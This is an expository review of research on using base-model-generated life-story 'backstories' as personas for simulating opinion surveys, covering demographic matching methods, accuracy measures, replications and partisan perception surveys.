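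Because stories are ordinary text, one group can generate them with a base model and another can use them with any model. Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) built *Anamnesis*, a web platform with 35,000 ready-made interview stories from base models. In one of their tests, they gave the stories to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google chat model, and asked it to choose the funnier captions for *New Yorker* cartoons. A ready-made collection provides varied stories, but a tuned model may still give similar answers after reading very different ones.

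## How backstories are matched to a target population

To simulate a national survey, a researcher needs stories whose speakers resemble the country's population, but the speakers in a pool of natural stories don't. Kang and colleagues estimated the demographics of the speakers in Anthology's stories and in their own interview stories, then compared both with 2021 US census figures.

| Group | US census | Anthology stories | Interview stories |
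|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 17.8% | 42.5% | 31.9% |
| Aged 65 or older | 22.7% | 7.7% | 17.8% |
| Women | 51.0% | 29.3% | 49.6% |
| High-school education or less | 37.9% | 14.8% | 21.9% |
| White | 63.7% | 40.8% | 46.6% |
| Hispanic | 15.9% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Anthology's speakers are mostly young and well educated, and few are women. The interview stories are closer to the census on everything in the table except the share of Hispanic speakers. Both sets of figures are estimates, because many stories don't include all of these facts.

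### Putting demographic questions to a story

Moon and colleagues asked each virtual persona the kind of demographic questions that human respondents answer. A virtual persona is a model prompted with one backstory and counted as one respondent. For age, education and income, they first had GPT-4o search the story for an explicit statement. In the prompt, they requested evidence before the answer and included the option "Was not mentioned" to discourage guessing.

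If GPT-4o did not find a trait in the story, Llama 3 received the story followed by a question such as "What is your age?" and answered it 40 times at a temperature of 1.0. If 24 answers are "65 or above" and 16 are "50–64", the story has a probability of 0.6 for the older group and 0.4 for the younger. For race, gender and party, Moon and colleagues always used the 40 answers, even if the story mentioned the trait. Kang and colleagues used GPT-4o to search for all six traits.

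Many of these stories, like the one about the roses, could belong to several kinds of people, so probabilities describe them better than single labels do. But the probabilities are rough, since an estimate of 0.5 from 40 answers has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

### Scoring each pair of human and story

The next step is to calculate how well every story fits every human respondent. Both papers use the product of the probabilities that the story has that human's traits:

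w(hᵢ, vⱼ) = P(dⱼ₁ = tᵢ₁) × P(dⱼ₂ = tᵢ₂) × … × P(dⱼₖ = tᵢₖ)

Here hᵢ is a human with known traits tᵢ₁ to tᵢₖ, and vⱼ is a virtual persona whose traits dⱼ₁ to dⱼₖ are uncertain. If the human is a white woman aged 65 or older, and the persona's story has probabilities of 0.6 for that age group, 0.5 for a woman and 0.9 for a white speaker, the weight of the pair is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27.

Because the probabilities are multiplied, a story gets zero weight if none of the 40 answers falls in the respondent's income bracket, however well it fits otherwise.

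The formula also treats the traits as independent. If a story is equally likely to come from a young woman or an old man, each of the four traits has a probability of 0.5. The formula therefore gives a young man a weight of 0.25, although the story doesn't fit him.

### Greedy and one-to-one assignment

Moon and colleagues tried two ways of assigning stories. Greedy matching gives each human the story with the highest weight, even if other humans already have it. One-to-one matching uses each story at most once and maximizes the total weight. The Hungarian algorithm, a method from 1955, finds that assignment without trying every combination.

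Real weights are usually small, since even a probability of 0.6 on each of five traits gives a weight of only 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. The table shows invented weights for two humans and three stories, all multiplied by ten to make them easier to read. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which assignment is best.

| | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
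| Human 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Story 1 has the highest weight for both humans, so greedy matching uses it twice, for a total of 0.72 + 0.60 = 1.32. One-to-one matching gives story 1 to human 1 and story 2 to human 2, for a total of 0.72 + 0.40 = 1.12. Swapping the two stories would give only 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90, and no assignment that uses story 3 exceeds 0.77. Human 2 gets a worse fit than under greedy matching, but the simulated sample contains two different people.

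How closely the stories can match the population depends on the pool. If we assume for simplicity that age, gender and education are independent of one another, Anthology's roughly 10,000 stories would include about 33 by women aged 65 or older with no more than a high-school education. Under the same assumption, a sample with the census make-up and the size of ATP Wave 34 on food and biomedical issues (2,537 people) would need about 111. One-to-one matching would have to give most of these women a story by someone outside their demographic group, while greedy matching would repeat the few that fit. With about 40,000 stories, Kang and colleagues could use one-to-one matching with fewer poor matches.

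### Matched and random stories compared

To test whether matching matters, Moon and colleagues also assigned stories to Wave 34 respondents at random. They compared the matched and random assignments on Wasserstein distance and on a correlation error, which measures how closely the relationships between simulated answers match those between human answers, such as whether people who worry about genetically modified food also worry about preservatives. The correlation error is the square root of the summed squared differences between the human and simulated correlations. Lower values are better on both measures.

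| Assignment | Llama-3-70B: distance | Llama-3-70B: correlation error | Mixtral-8x22B: distance | Mixtral-8x22B: correlation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.270 | 1.362 | 0.274 | 0.814 |
| One-to-one | 0.229 | 1.287 | 0.257 | 0.869 |
| Greedy | 0.227 | 1.070 | 0.247 | 0.851 |
| Human split-half floor | 0.057 | 0.418 | 0.057 | 0.418 |

Matching reduced the distance for both models, though by much less for Mixtral. Greedy matching did slightly better than one-to-one matching, which Moon and colleagues attribute to the limited number of stories. Matching also lowered the correlation error for Llama, but not for Mixtral, where random assignment had the lowest error. For this wave, there is therefore fairly good evidence that matching improves the spread of answers to single questions, but not that it improves the pattern across questions.

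Moon and colleagues describe the differences between random and greedy matching for Llama as 18 and 27 per cent, apparently dividing by the lower figure each time. As reductions from the random result, they are 16 and 21 per cent. The abstract gives the same 18 and 27 per cent as Anthology's improvement without mentioning random assignment, so readers could easily mistake them for gains over demographic prompts.

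### Adding the respondent's demographics to the story

After matching a person to a story, Moon and colleagues append that person's demographics to the story, either as questions and answers or as a short biography. The survey questions come next. In one published example, a 29-year-old describes leaving law enforcement and becoming a regional library manager in Texas. The story doesn't state the speaker's gender, race or income. The appended question and answer identify her as a white woman aged 18 to 29, a high-school graduate, with an income of $100,000 to $150,000.

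The method therefore combines a story with a demographic persona prompt. Comparing it with a demographic prompt alone is fair because both contain the same facts about the respondent, but the result can't be attributed only to the story.

Randomly assigned stories can give worse results than no story. With Llama, their distance was 0.270, worse than 0.254 for a biography without a story and 0.238 for questions and answers, even though the same demographics were appended. With Mixtral, random stories were worse than the biography (0.260) but better than questions and answers (0.347). A likely reason for the worse results is that a random story can contradict the demographics appended to it. The 23-year-old guitarist from Queens, for example, may be listed as over 65.

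Matched stories may do better because they contain useful information about the kind of person the respondent is, or merely because they contradict the appended demographics less often. To separate these explanations, Moon and colleagues would have needed to test matched stories without the appended demographics.

The test of the Anamnesis platform by Yu and colleagues comes close to this. They had the model answer the survey using each story before matching the stories to human respondents, so the model can't have seen the respondents' demographics when it answered. The matched answers were still closer to the human answers than answers from demographic prompts were, which suggests that matching does more than avoid contradictions. But Yu and colleagues used a different model and the longer interview stories, some of which discuss politics and vaccination directly.

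### Choosing stories when there are no human records

All these tests used the records of people who had already taken the survey. A researcher planning a new survey has no such records, only a description of the population. As of July 2026, Anamnesis offers two ways to choose backstories based on such a description.

Top-K ranking treats the target population as one group. For "women aged 25 to 44", the platform adds a story's probabilities for the age brackets 25–34 and 35–44, then multiplies the sum by its probability for a woman. A story with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 gets a score of (0.5 + 0.3) × 0.9 = 0.72. The platform then selects the K highest-scoring stories, where K is the number the researcher requested.

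This ranking does not balance other traits within the group, so nearly all the women it selects could be 30, or Democrats. It also favours stories that make the speaker's demographics obvious. A woman who doesn't mention her gender will rank below one who talks about being a mother, although many women would tell their life story without mentioning their gender.

Balanced matching is for researchers who want fixed numbers from each subgroup:

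1. The platform combines the chosen categories into cells. Two genders and four age groups make eight cells.
2. It divides the sample among the cells, equally or by weights that the researcher sets. A sample of 48 gives six places per cell.
3. It keeps the 50 best-fitting stories for each cell, at most 400 in this example.
4. It fills the places from these stories with the Hungarian algorithm, using each story at most once.

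The algorithm works from a shortlist because its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of stories, so using all 34,907 would take too long in a web browser. For the same reason, balanced matching allows no more than 50 simulated respondents. With 50 respondents, the estimated share choosing an option that half the population favours has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and six people per cell give almost no information about differences between cells. Equal cells also don't represent the national population unless the researcher supplies suitable weights.

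Researchers can add traits that the pool lacks, such as marital status or occupation. The platform asks the model about the new trait for every story and stores the probability of each answer. It reads these probabilities directly from the model where possible and otherwise estimates them by repeating the question.

Yu and colleagues didn't test either way of choosing stories in their survey experiment. They selected Top-K ranking but set no demographic filter, so the platform shuffled the stories. For two of the three ATP waves, they used the entire pool. They then matched the answers to individual human records with the greedy and one-to-one methods from Anthology. Their results support matching to known respondents but don't show how accurate a simulation is when the researcher has no respondents to match.

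### What matching cannot fix

Moon and colleagues warn that giving minority groups their proper share of the sample doesn't make the simulation equally good for them. They argue that fewer backstories are available for these groups, so the matches are poorer and the predictions less accurate. On Wave 34, greedy matching with Llama gave a distance of 0.233 for White respondents and 0.311 for everyone else. The distance was 0.200 for people aged 18 to 49 and 0.303 for those aged 65 or older.

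Thin coverage probably isn't the main cause of these gaps, because question-and-answer profiles need no stories and their distances rose just as much, from 0.250 to 0.323 by race and from 0.229 to 0.329 by age. The smaller groups' higher split-half floors explain a small part of each gap, but most of the rest must come from how the model answers for these people. More stories by older or non-white speakers would improve the matches but might not correct the model's answers.

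Matching equalises only the traits that researchers match on. If most of the older speakers in the pool resemble older people who write at length online, the simulated sample will have the right number of older people but won't represent older people in general. Ordinary polls have the same problem when pollsters weight respondents by age and education.

The labels themselves are harder to check because an invented speaker has no true race or party to compare with the model's guess. In Anthology, Llama 3 guessed each speaker's party, and a model from the same family then answered the survey. If both models associate churchgoing too strongly with Republicans, the first will label churchgoing speakers as Republicans and the second may then give them stereotypically Republican opinions. Greedy matching can make this worse by choosing the stories whose labels the first model was most certain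 of. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their inferred labels may contain errors and stereotypes, and advise validating important findings with human participants.

Using the same model to label the backstories and answer the survey does have an advantage, though. If Llama labels the speaker as a woman, it will probably also answer as it predicts a woman would, so its label may be the most relevant one. This advantage disappears when a different model answers the survey, as Anamnesis allows.

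Researchers can select personas by their questionnaire answers instead of by demographic labels. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) started with more than 160,000 short personas that a model had written from real people's blog, Reddit and Twitter posts. They gave each persona a personality questionnaire that a million people had also answered. They compared how common each persona's pattern of answers was among the people and among the personas, and kept the 70 per cent of personas whose patterns were most under-represented among the personas. They then sampled from this group, favouring personas whose answers needed the least change to match the human ones. They report that the resulting set matched human answers more closely than existing persona collections did.

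Selecting personas by their answers can correct a skew that demographic matching does not, but it requires human answers to at least one questionnaire, and a good fit on personality may not carry over to politics or food. It can also hide a model's faults. If the model makes everybody too agreeable, selection will favour disagreeable personas to compensate, and the distribution of answers will look right even though the model still misrepresents each persona.

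## How closely backstory personas match opinion surveys

Moon and colleagues tested Anthology on three ATP waves that already had human answers. They used eight questions from Wave 34 (food and biomedical issues), seven from Wave 92 (politics) and six from Wave 99 (artificial intelligence and human enhancement), all with ordered answer options. In Wave 34, for example, people say how likely genetically modified food is to cause health problems. For the Wave 92 questions, they say whether developments such as legal same-sex marriage or more guns are good or bad for society. In Wave 99, they say how excited or concerned they would be if AI programs could do household chores or make important life decisions for people.

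The model answered each wave's questions one at a time, in order. Every prompt after the first contained the persona, the earlier questions with the model's answers, and an instruction to keep those answers in mind. Like Pew, the researchers randomly reversed the order of the answer options. They simulated all 2,537 respondents to Wave 34 and a random 2,500 from each of the other two waves.

The study compared two demographic prompts, Bio and QA, with three backstory variants: demographics-primed stories, natural stories with greedy matching, and natural stories with one-to-one matching. All three variants included the respondent's demographics after the story.

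### Two measures of how answers fit together

The Wasserstein distance compares answers to one question at a time, so a simulation could match the survey on every question and still combine the answers in ways that people don't. Moon and colleagues used two other measures to check for this.

One measure is the correlation error used in the comparison of matching methods. It is the square root of the summed squared differences between human and simulated correlations. Eight questions form 28 pairs, and the sum counts each pair twice. If all 28 correlations were off by 0.1, the error would be √(56 × 0.1²), or about 0.75. The error grows with the number of questions, so results from different waves aren't directly comparable.

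The other measure is Cronbach's alpha, which summarises how consistently people answer a set of questions. In its standardised form, for k questions with an average correlation of r, it is

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Eight questions with an average correlation of 0.3 have a Cronbach's alpha of 2.4 / 3.1, or about 0.77. For the human respondents, alpha was 0.784 on Wave 34, 0.641 on Wave 92 and 0.830 on Wave 99.

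Alpha does not show which answers go together, and a simulation can reach the human level for the wrong reason. With QA prompts, the small base model Llama-3-8B had an alpha of 0.779 on Wave 34, almost exactly the human figure, although its answers to individual questions were far from the human ones. Moon and colleagues attribute the high alpha to the model's tendency to repeat the option it had just chosen.

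### Distances on the three waves

The table gives the better demographic prompt and the best backstory variant for each wave and base model. The last column gives the share of the avoidable error the backstory removed. For Llama on Wave 34, this is (0.238 − 0.227) / (0.238 − 0.057), or about 6 per cent.

| Model and wave | Best demographic prompt | Best backstory variant | Human split-half floor | Reduction in distance | Share of gap to floor closed |
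|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, Wave 34 | 0.238 (QA) | 0.227 (natural, greedy) | 0.057 | 4.6% | 6% |
| Llama-3-70B, Wave 92 | 0.348 (Bio) | 0.313 (natural, greedy) | 0.091 | 10.1% | 14% |
| Llama-3-70B, Wave 99 | 0.296 (Bio) | 0.288 (natural, greedy) | 0.081 | 2.7% | 4% |
| Mixtral-8x22B, Wave 34 | 0.260 (Bio) | 0.236 (primed) | 0.057 | 9.2% | 12% |
| Mixtral-8x22B, Wave 92 | 0.359 (Bio) | 0.378 (primed) | 0.091 | −5.3% | −7% |
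| Mixtral-8x22B, Wave 99 | 0.237 (Bio) | 0.215 (primed) | 0.081 | 9.3% | 14% |

Backstories brought the simulated answers closer to the human answers in five of the six comparisons, but only slightly. Even the best results closed at most 14 per cent of the gap between the original distance and the distance separating two halves of the human sample. The simulated answers were still about three to four times as far from the human answers as the two halves were from each other.

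In Moon and colleagues' own table, the Bio prompt beat every backstory variant with Mixtral on Wave 92. This contradicts their claim that Anthology consistently outperforms the other methods on all metrics and for both models.

Choosing the best of three backstory variants after seeing the results also makes the method look better than it is. Natural stories with greedy matching were the best variant for Llama on every wave, but with Mixtral they had a higher error than the Bio prompt on two waves, Wave 92 (0.392 against 0.359) and Wave 99 (0.320 against 0.237). A researcher who had chosen this variant in advance would have had 35 per cent more error on Wave 99 than with the Bio prompt.

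For Mixtral, the format of the demographic prompt mattered more than whether the prompt included a story. Switching from QA to Bio reduced the distance by 0.070 to 0.158, depending on the wave, while using a backstory instead of Bio reduced it by at most 0.024. Comparing backstories only with QA prompts would have made them appear to help Mixtral a great deal.

### Correlations between answers

The evidence for backstories is somewhat better on the correlation error.

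| Model and wave | Best demographic prompt | Natural stories, greedy matching | Best backstory variant | Human split-half floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, Wave 34 | 1.107 | 1.070 | 1.070 (natural, greedy) | 0.418 |
| Llama-3-70B, Wave 92 | 1.032 | 0.973 | 0.965 (primed) | 0.411 |
| Llama-3-70B, Wave 99 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.686 (natural, one-to-one) | 0.327 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, Wave 34 | 1.008 | 0.851 | 0.851 (natural, greedy) | 0.418 |
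| Mixtral-8x22B, Wave 92 | 0.851 | 0.981 | 0.531 (primed) | 0.411 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, Wave 99 | 1.086 | 0.951 | 0.843 (natural, one-to-one) | 0.327 |

A backstory variant had the lowest error in every comparison, but it was not always the same variant. Primed stories were the best for both models on Wave 92 and the worst for both on Wave 99. With Mixtral on Wave 99, they gave the lowest distance of any method (0.215) but the highest correlation error (1.422), so a method can match the survey well on individual questions and still misrepresent how the answers correlate.

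An error of 1.070 on Wave 34 means a typical correlation was off by 0.14, while correlations from two halves of the human sample typically differed by 0.06. Both models gave less consistent answers than people on Waves 34 and 99, whatever the prompt. On Wave 34, Llama's alpha was 0.708 with natural stories and greedy matching and 0.681 with QA prompts, while the human respondents' alpha was 0.784.

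### Where the headline figures come from

The Anthology paper's abstract reports gains of 18 and 27 per cent, which the body of the paper gives as the gains of greedy matching over random matching (see the previous section).

Moon and colleagues write in their introduction that the gains of up to 18 and 27 per cent concern under-represented groups. They may have been referring to two entries in the subgroup tables that give the same figures. For people aged 18 to 49, the distance fell by 18 per cent, from 0.244 with the Bio prompt to 0.200 with backstories. For women, the correlation error fell by 27 per cent, from 1.038 to 0.761. But women and people under 50 are hardly under-represented in a US survey, and in both cases QA was the stronger demographic prompt. Compared with QA, the reductions are 13 and 20 per cent.

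For Llama, backstories improved the simulation of the whole public by 3 to 10 per cent on distance and 3 to 11 per cent on correlation error, even with the best variant chosen afterwards. The headline figures don't measure this improvement under either reading.

### Results by subgroup

Moon and colleagues split the Wave 34 respondents by race, age, education and gender, and repeated the comparison for each group using Llama-3-70B and greedily matched natural stories. The demographic figure in the table is the better of the Bio and QA results on each measure.

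| Group | Distance: demographic → backstory | Reduction | Correlation error: demographic → backstory |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.250 → 0.233 | 7% | 1.187 → 1.216 |
| Other racial groups | 0.323 → 0.311 | 4% | 0.828 → 0.778 |
| Aged 18–49 | 0.229 → 0.200 | 13% | 1.091 → 1.193 |
| Aged 50–64 | 0.258 → 0.242 | 6% | 1.220 → 1.215 |
| Aged 65 or older | 0.318 → 0.303 | 5% | 1.000 → 0.943 |
| High school or less | 0.258 → 0.248 | 4% | 1.177 → 1.227 |
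| At least some college | 0.238 → 0.212 | 11% | 1.101 → 1.269 |
| Men | 0.243 → 0.213 | 12% | 0.899 → 1.313 |
| Women | 0.280 → 0.263 | 6% | 0.953 → 0.761 |

Backstories brought the answers closer to the survey results for all nine groups, which is the most consistent result in the paper. The nine comparisons are less independent than they look, because the groups are different ways of dividing the same people, who answered the same eight questions.

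Backstories reduced the distance most for groups that demographic prompts already simulated best, which were younger people, men and people with some college education. This slightly widened the gaps between groups. The distance for people aged 65 or older exceeded that for people under 50 by 0.089 with the better demographic prompt and by 0.103 with backstories.

The correlation error fell for only four of the nine groups, although the table captions describe the improvement as consistent. It rose by almost half for men. It fell for women, people aged 65 or older and racial groups other than White, so this measure gives some support to the claim about under-represented groups.

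The paper also exaggerates one of these results. It reports a difference of 0.220, or 48 per cent, between the QA prompt and backstories for people with no more than a high-school education. The actual difference was 0.120 (0.368 against 0.248), and the 48 per cent again comes from dividing the difference by the smaller score. The Bio prompt scored 0.258 for this group, so the real advantage of the backstories was 0.010.

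### Base and tuned models compared

Moon and colleagues ran Wave 34 on three instruction-tuned models and one smaller base model as well.

| Model | Type | Best demographic prompt | Best backstory variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Base | 0.238 | 0.227 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Base | 0.260 | 0.236 |
| Llama-3-8B | Base | 0.432 | 0.383 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.422 | 0.413 |
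| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.532 | 0.464 |
| GPT-3.5 | Instruction-tuned | 0.414 | 0.443 |

The lowest distance from the human answers was 0.227 with the base version of Llama-3-70B and 0.413 with the tuned version. That difference is about 17 times the 0.011 reduction that backstories produced with the base version. With a backstory, even Llama-3-8B, which has roughly a ninth of the parameters, came closer to the human answers than any tuned model.

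One figure in the table is doubtful because the paper gives identical QA results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 on all three measures, to three decimal places. One of the two rows is probably a copying error. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the other results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct range from 0.413 to 0.462.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The comparison is good evidence that assistant training hurt survey simulation at the time, at least when researchers collected one answer per simulated person, but it can't show how much that training hurts simulation with current models.

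### A replication from the same group

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on their Anamnesis platform in 2026, using the same 21 questions and Llama-3.1-8B. Greedily matched stories gave the lowest distance on every wave.

| Wave | Best demographic prompt | Backstories, greedy matching | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.235 (QA) | 0.147 | 37% |
| 92 | 0.346 (Bio) | 0.218 | 37% |
| 99 | 0.180 (QA) | 0.139 | 23% |

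These reductions are several times larger than the original ones for Llama-3-70B. The correlation error also fell on every wave, for example from 1.481 to 0.837 on Wave 34 with one-to-one matching.

Two of the four authors, Joseph Suh and David Chan, also worked on Anthology, so this is not an independent replication. Yu and colleagues also changed the method, using the longer interview stories without appending demographics to them. The larger gains could come from either change or from the new model.

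The demographic prompts also gave very different distances in the two studies. On Wave 34, the distances were 0.432 and 0.454 with Llama-3-8B in the original paper, but 0.235 and 0.258 with Llama-3.1-8B on Anamnesis. The two models are closely related and the same size, so differences in the prompts or procedure may explain part of the gap. If so, distances can be compared directly only within each paper.

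The remaining error is probably larger than the paper's table suggests. Yu and colleagues list the same human floors as the original paper, 0.091 for Wave 92 and 0.081 for Wave 99, although they compared their simulation with more than 10,000 respondents per wave instead of the original's 2,500. Random differences between halves of a sample shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the floors for the larger samples should be about 0.04.

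### Tests by other groups

*SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to an independent replication of Anthology. It built personas from real people's posts on the social network Bluesky and compared them with Anthology's stories on Waves 34 and 99, using the same questions, greedy matching and measures as the original paper. Three base models, Llama 3 8B and the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma, were each used both to estimate the speakers' demographics and to answer the survey, which made nine combinations per wave.

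Anthology's stories gave an average distance of 0.35 on Wave 34 and 0.43 on Wave 99, compared with 0.227 and 0.288 in the original paper. Most of the difference is probably because the models that answered the survey were smaller. When Llama 3 8B answered the Wave 34 questions, the distances were slightly lower than Moon and colleagues had reported for the same model.

The correlations, however, did not replicate even with the same model.

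| Greedily matched Anthology stories, Wave 34 | Distance | Correlation error | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues, Llama-3-70B | 0.227 | 1.070 | 0.708 |
| Moon and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 0.416 | 1.229 | 0.717 |
| Rahimzadeh and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 0.353–0.385 | 2.38–2.45 | 0.345–0.379 |
| Human split-half figures | 0.057 | 0.418 | 0.784 |

A correlation error of 2.4 is very large. The human alpha implies an average correlation of about 0.31 between the eight questions, so a simulation whose answers to different questions were uncorrelated would have an error of at least 0.31 × √56, or about 2.3. By this measure, the opinions of the simulated people in the replication were no more coherent than if a different persona had answered each question.

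The cause is unclear, since Rahimzadeh and colleagues report using Anthology's prompts and settings. If their prompts did not include a persona's earlier answers, that could produce such a result. They also say Llama-3-70B wrote the stories, while Moon and colleagues name davinci-002, so the two studies may have used different pools of stories. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the original results on correlations deserve less confidence than those on distances.

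The replication doesn't show whether backstories beat demographic prompts, because it didn't test demographic prompts. The Bluesky personas did about as well as Anthology's stories on Wave 34 (0.35) and somewhat better on Wave 99 (0.38). Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer contradictions in their personas. A model acting as a judge found at least one contradiction in 63 per cent of Anthology's stories and 18 per cent of theirs, but it agreed with human annotators only 69 per cent of the time. The published example of an Anthology contradiction is a claim that *The Lion King* and *Mary Poppins* came out around the same time, which is a factual mistake a real person might also make.

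*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* objects to using the correlation error as a measure. Random answers pull all correlations towards zero, so if a model's simulated people are too ideologically consistent, adding noise will lower the error without making them more realistic. To detect this, the paper measures how consistently a simulated person would answer the same question twice, and compares the result with real people who answered ten days apart.

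Researchers tested a version of Anthology and several other kinds of persona on Qwen3.8-27B, a recent instruction-tuned model. With the best settings for each, the personas had correlation errors of 1.46 to 1.87, not far above the 1.10 between two human samples. But their answers were only 33 to 59 per cent as reliable as those of real people. When the researchers adjusted the probabilities to make the personas answer more consistently, the errors rose to 2.24 to 2.54. Their own method, which gives each simulated person fixed disagreements with their party, had an error of 1.68, and its answers were nearly as reliable as real people's.

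This criticism applies less to the original Anthology results. The base models' answers were too weakly correlated on two of the three waves, so extra noise would generally have made the match worse. Still, Moon and colleagues did not ask any persona the same question twice, so their results can't show whether a backstory gives a simulated person stable opinions.

More indirect evidence comes from *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented short persona descriptions for each demographic group. On ATP Waves 26 and 29, these descriptions gave larger distances (0.311 and 0.237) than a prompt with a single fact such as "You are Male" (0.287 and 0.194). They were not life stories from a base model, but the results show that invented detail doesn't automatically improve a simulation.

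### Choosing the funnier caption

Yu and colleagues also tested backstories outside opinion surveys, on the *New Yorker* caption contest, where readers vote on captions for a cartoon. For each of 49 contests, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the cartoon and two captions and asked it to pick the funnier one, 20 times with backstories and 20 times with short demographic descriptions.

In 59.2 per cent of contests (95 per cent confidence interval 45.2 to 71.8), most of the 20 choices made with backstories went to the caption that people had preferred. With demographic descriptions, the figure was 51.0 per cent (37.5 to 64.4). Guessing would get 50 per cent. The two confidence intervals overlap heavily.

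Both methods judged the same contests, so overlapping intervals alone don't rule out a real difference. But the percentages correspond to 29 and 25 contests. Even if backstories had corrected four mistakes and introduced none, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The individual votes contain more information than the majorities. The average share of votes for the human favourite rose from 52.0 to 59.8 per cent, which is between one and two more of the 20 votes per cartoon. This gain of 7.8 percentage points (confidence interval 3.2 to 12.8) is unlikely to be due to chance.

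However, a larger share for the winner doesn't necessarily mean a better simulation of the voters. If 55 per cent of people prefer a caption, a simulated share of 60 per cent is no closer than one of 50 per cent. Yu and colleagues did not compare the simulated shares with the human ones, so we know that backstories moved the model towards the popular choice but not whether they reproduced how divided people were.

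### Few questions and published answers

The original experiment and the replications on ATP waves all draw on the same 21 questions, far fewer than the 500 contentious questions on which Santurkar and colleagues tested their demographic prompts. The questions within each wave are also similar. Four of the eight in Wave 34 concern genetically modified food, and all six in Wave 99 have the same wording except for what the AI program does.

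With so few questions, one of them can decide the result. Llama's gain of 0.008 on Wave 99 adds up to 0.048 over the six questions, which could come from moving about 5 per cent of the answers to one question by one option. Moon and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these differences. Simulating 2,500 people reduces the random error in the answers to these questions, but it doesn't show whether the same method would do better on others.

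The survey results may also have been in the models' training data. Pew publishes the share of people who chose each answer, and all three surveys took place between 2018 and 2021, before Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x22B were released in 2024. Moon and colleagues did not check for this.

The models didn't just reproduce the published shares, since that would have brought the distances close to zero. Partial memorisation could still make the simulations look better than they would on a new survey. It would probably affect the comparison between prompts less, because every condition uses the same model, but one kind of prompt might bring out memorised results more than another. A cleaner test would use questions that people answered only after the model's training data ends.

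## Simulating how groups see themselves and each other

Surveys also measure what people think of groups. A Democrat might be asked whether most Republicans would support reducing the number of voting stations in Democratic towns. Her answer is a perception, a belief about what a group is like. If she is asked how warmly Republicans feel towards Democrats, her answer is a meta-perception, a belief about what another group thinks of one's own.

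People often misjudge the views of the other party's members. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans answered six questions about environmentally friendly consumption and guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats thought the average Republican opposed green products, but Republicans moderately supported them. Republicans were only slightly wrong about Democrats. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025), participants overestimated the other party's support for political violence and undemocratic practices on every question.

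A simulation has to reproduce these mistakes, which makes such questions harder than questions about a person's own opinions. For example, a model must express moderate views of green products when it answers as a Republican, but exaggerate Republicans' dislike of them, as real Democrats do, when it answers as a Democrat guessing what Republicans think. A model that had learned only the stereotype that Republicans dislike green products would exaggerate in both roles, so its simulated Democrats would seem to be right. A model with perfect knowledge of both parties would also fail if its simulated Democrats shared that knowledge, because they would guess correctly.

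Accuracy and realism can therefore conflict. In the green-products study, a chatbot playing a Republican reflected Republican attitudes more accurately than Democrats' beliefs did. This helped correct Democrats' beliefs, but a simulated Democrat who saw Republicans that accurately would be unrealistic.

### Ratings of the two parties

Kang and colleagues used five base models to simulate three published surveys. They compared their interview backstories with Anthology's shorter stories and with demographic prompts in the QA, Bio and Portray formats.

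The simplest of the three surveys is ATP Wave 110, from the summer of 2022. Respondents used a five-point scale to compare Democrats and Republicans with other Americans on morality, hard work, open-mindedness, intelligence and honesty. The hostility gap is how much better a party's own members rate it than members of the other party do. Among the human respondents, the gap was 1.63 points for Democrats and 1.61 for Republicans.

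| Model | Gap with QA (Dem. / Rep.) | Gap with interview backstories | Distance with QA | Distance with interview backstories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 0.05 / 0.12 | 1.02 / 1.07 | 0.174 / 0.215 | 0.080 / 0.136 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.69 / 0.59 | 1.26 / 1.32 | 0.134 / 0.142 | 0.092 / 0.126 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.76 / 1.02 | 0.209 / 0.242 | 0.102 / 0.140 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.70 / 0.94 | 0.260 / 0.241 | 0.094 / 0.143 |
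| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.70 / 0.94 | 0.194 / 0.345 | 0.081 / 0.140 |

With QA prompts, four of the five models produced almost no hostility, although the prompts stated the person's party. Interview backstories made the gap much wider, but even the best result, with Mixtral, was about a fifth smaller than the human gap. Anthology's stories did nearly as well with Mistral-Small (1.00 and 1.01), and with both Qwen models they came closer to the human gap for Democrats than interview backstories did.

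Respondents to this survey gave only their own opinions of the parties, so it doesn't test misperceptions. A model can do well mostly by predicting that partisans prefer their own side, which makes the failure of the QA prompts striking.

The distances look small next to the errors, probably because the researchers divided them by the length of the scale. With QA prompts on Mistral-Small, the gaps were about 1.5 points too small, so at least one party's average ratings must have been off by about 0.75 points. An unscaled distance can't be smaller than the error in the average. If the researchers divided by four, a distance of 0.080 is about a third of a point on the answer scale.

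### Expectations about undermining democracy

The second survey, by Braley and colleagues, does measure misperceptions. In 2021, 813 Democrats and 723 Republicans said whether they would support each of six ways of harming the other party, such as ignoring court rulings by its judges, freezing its journalists' social media accounts or using violence to block its laws. They also said whether they thought most members of the other party would do the same to them.

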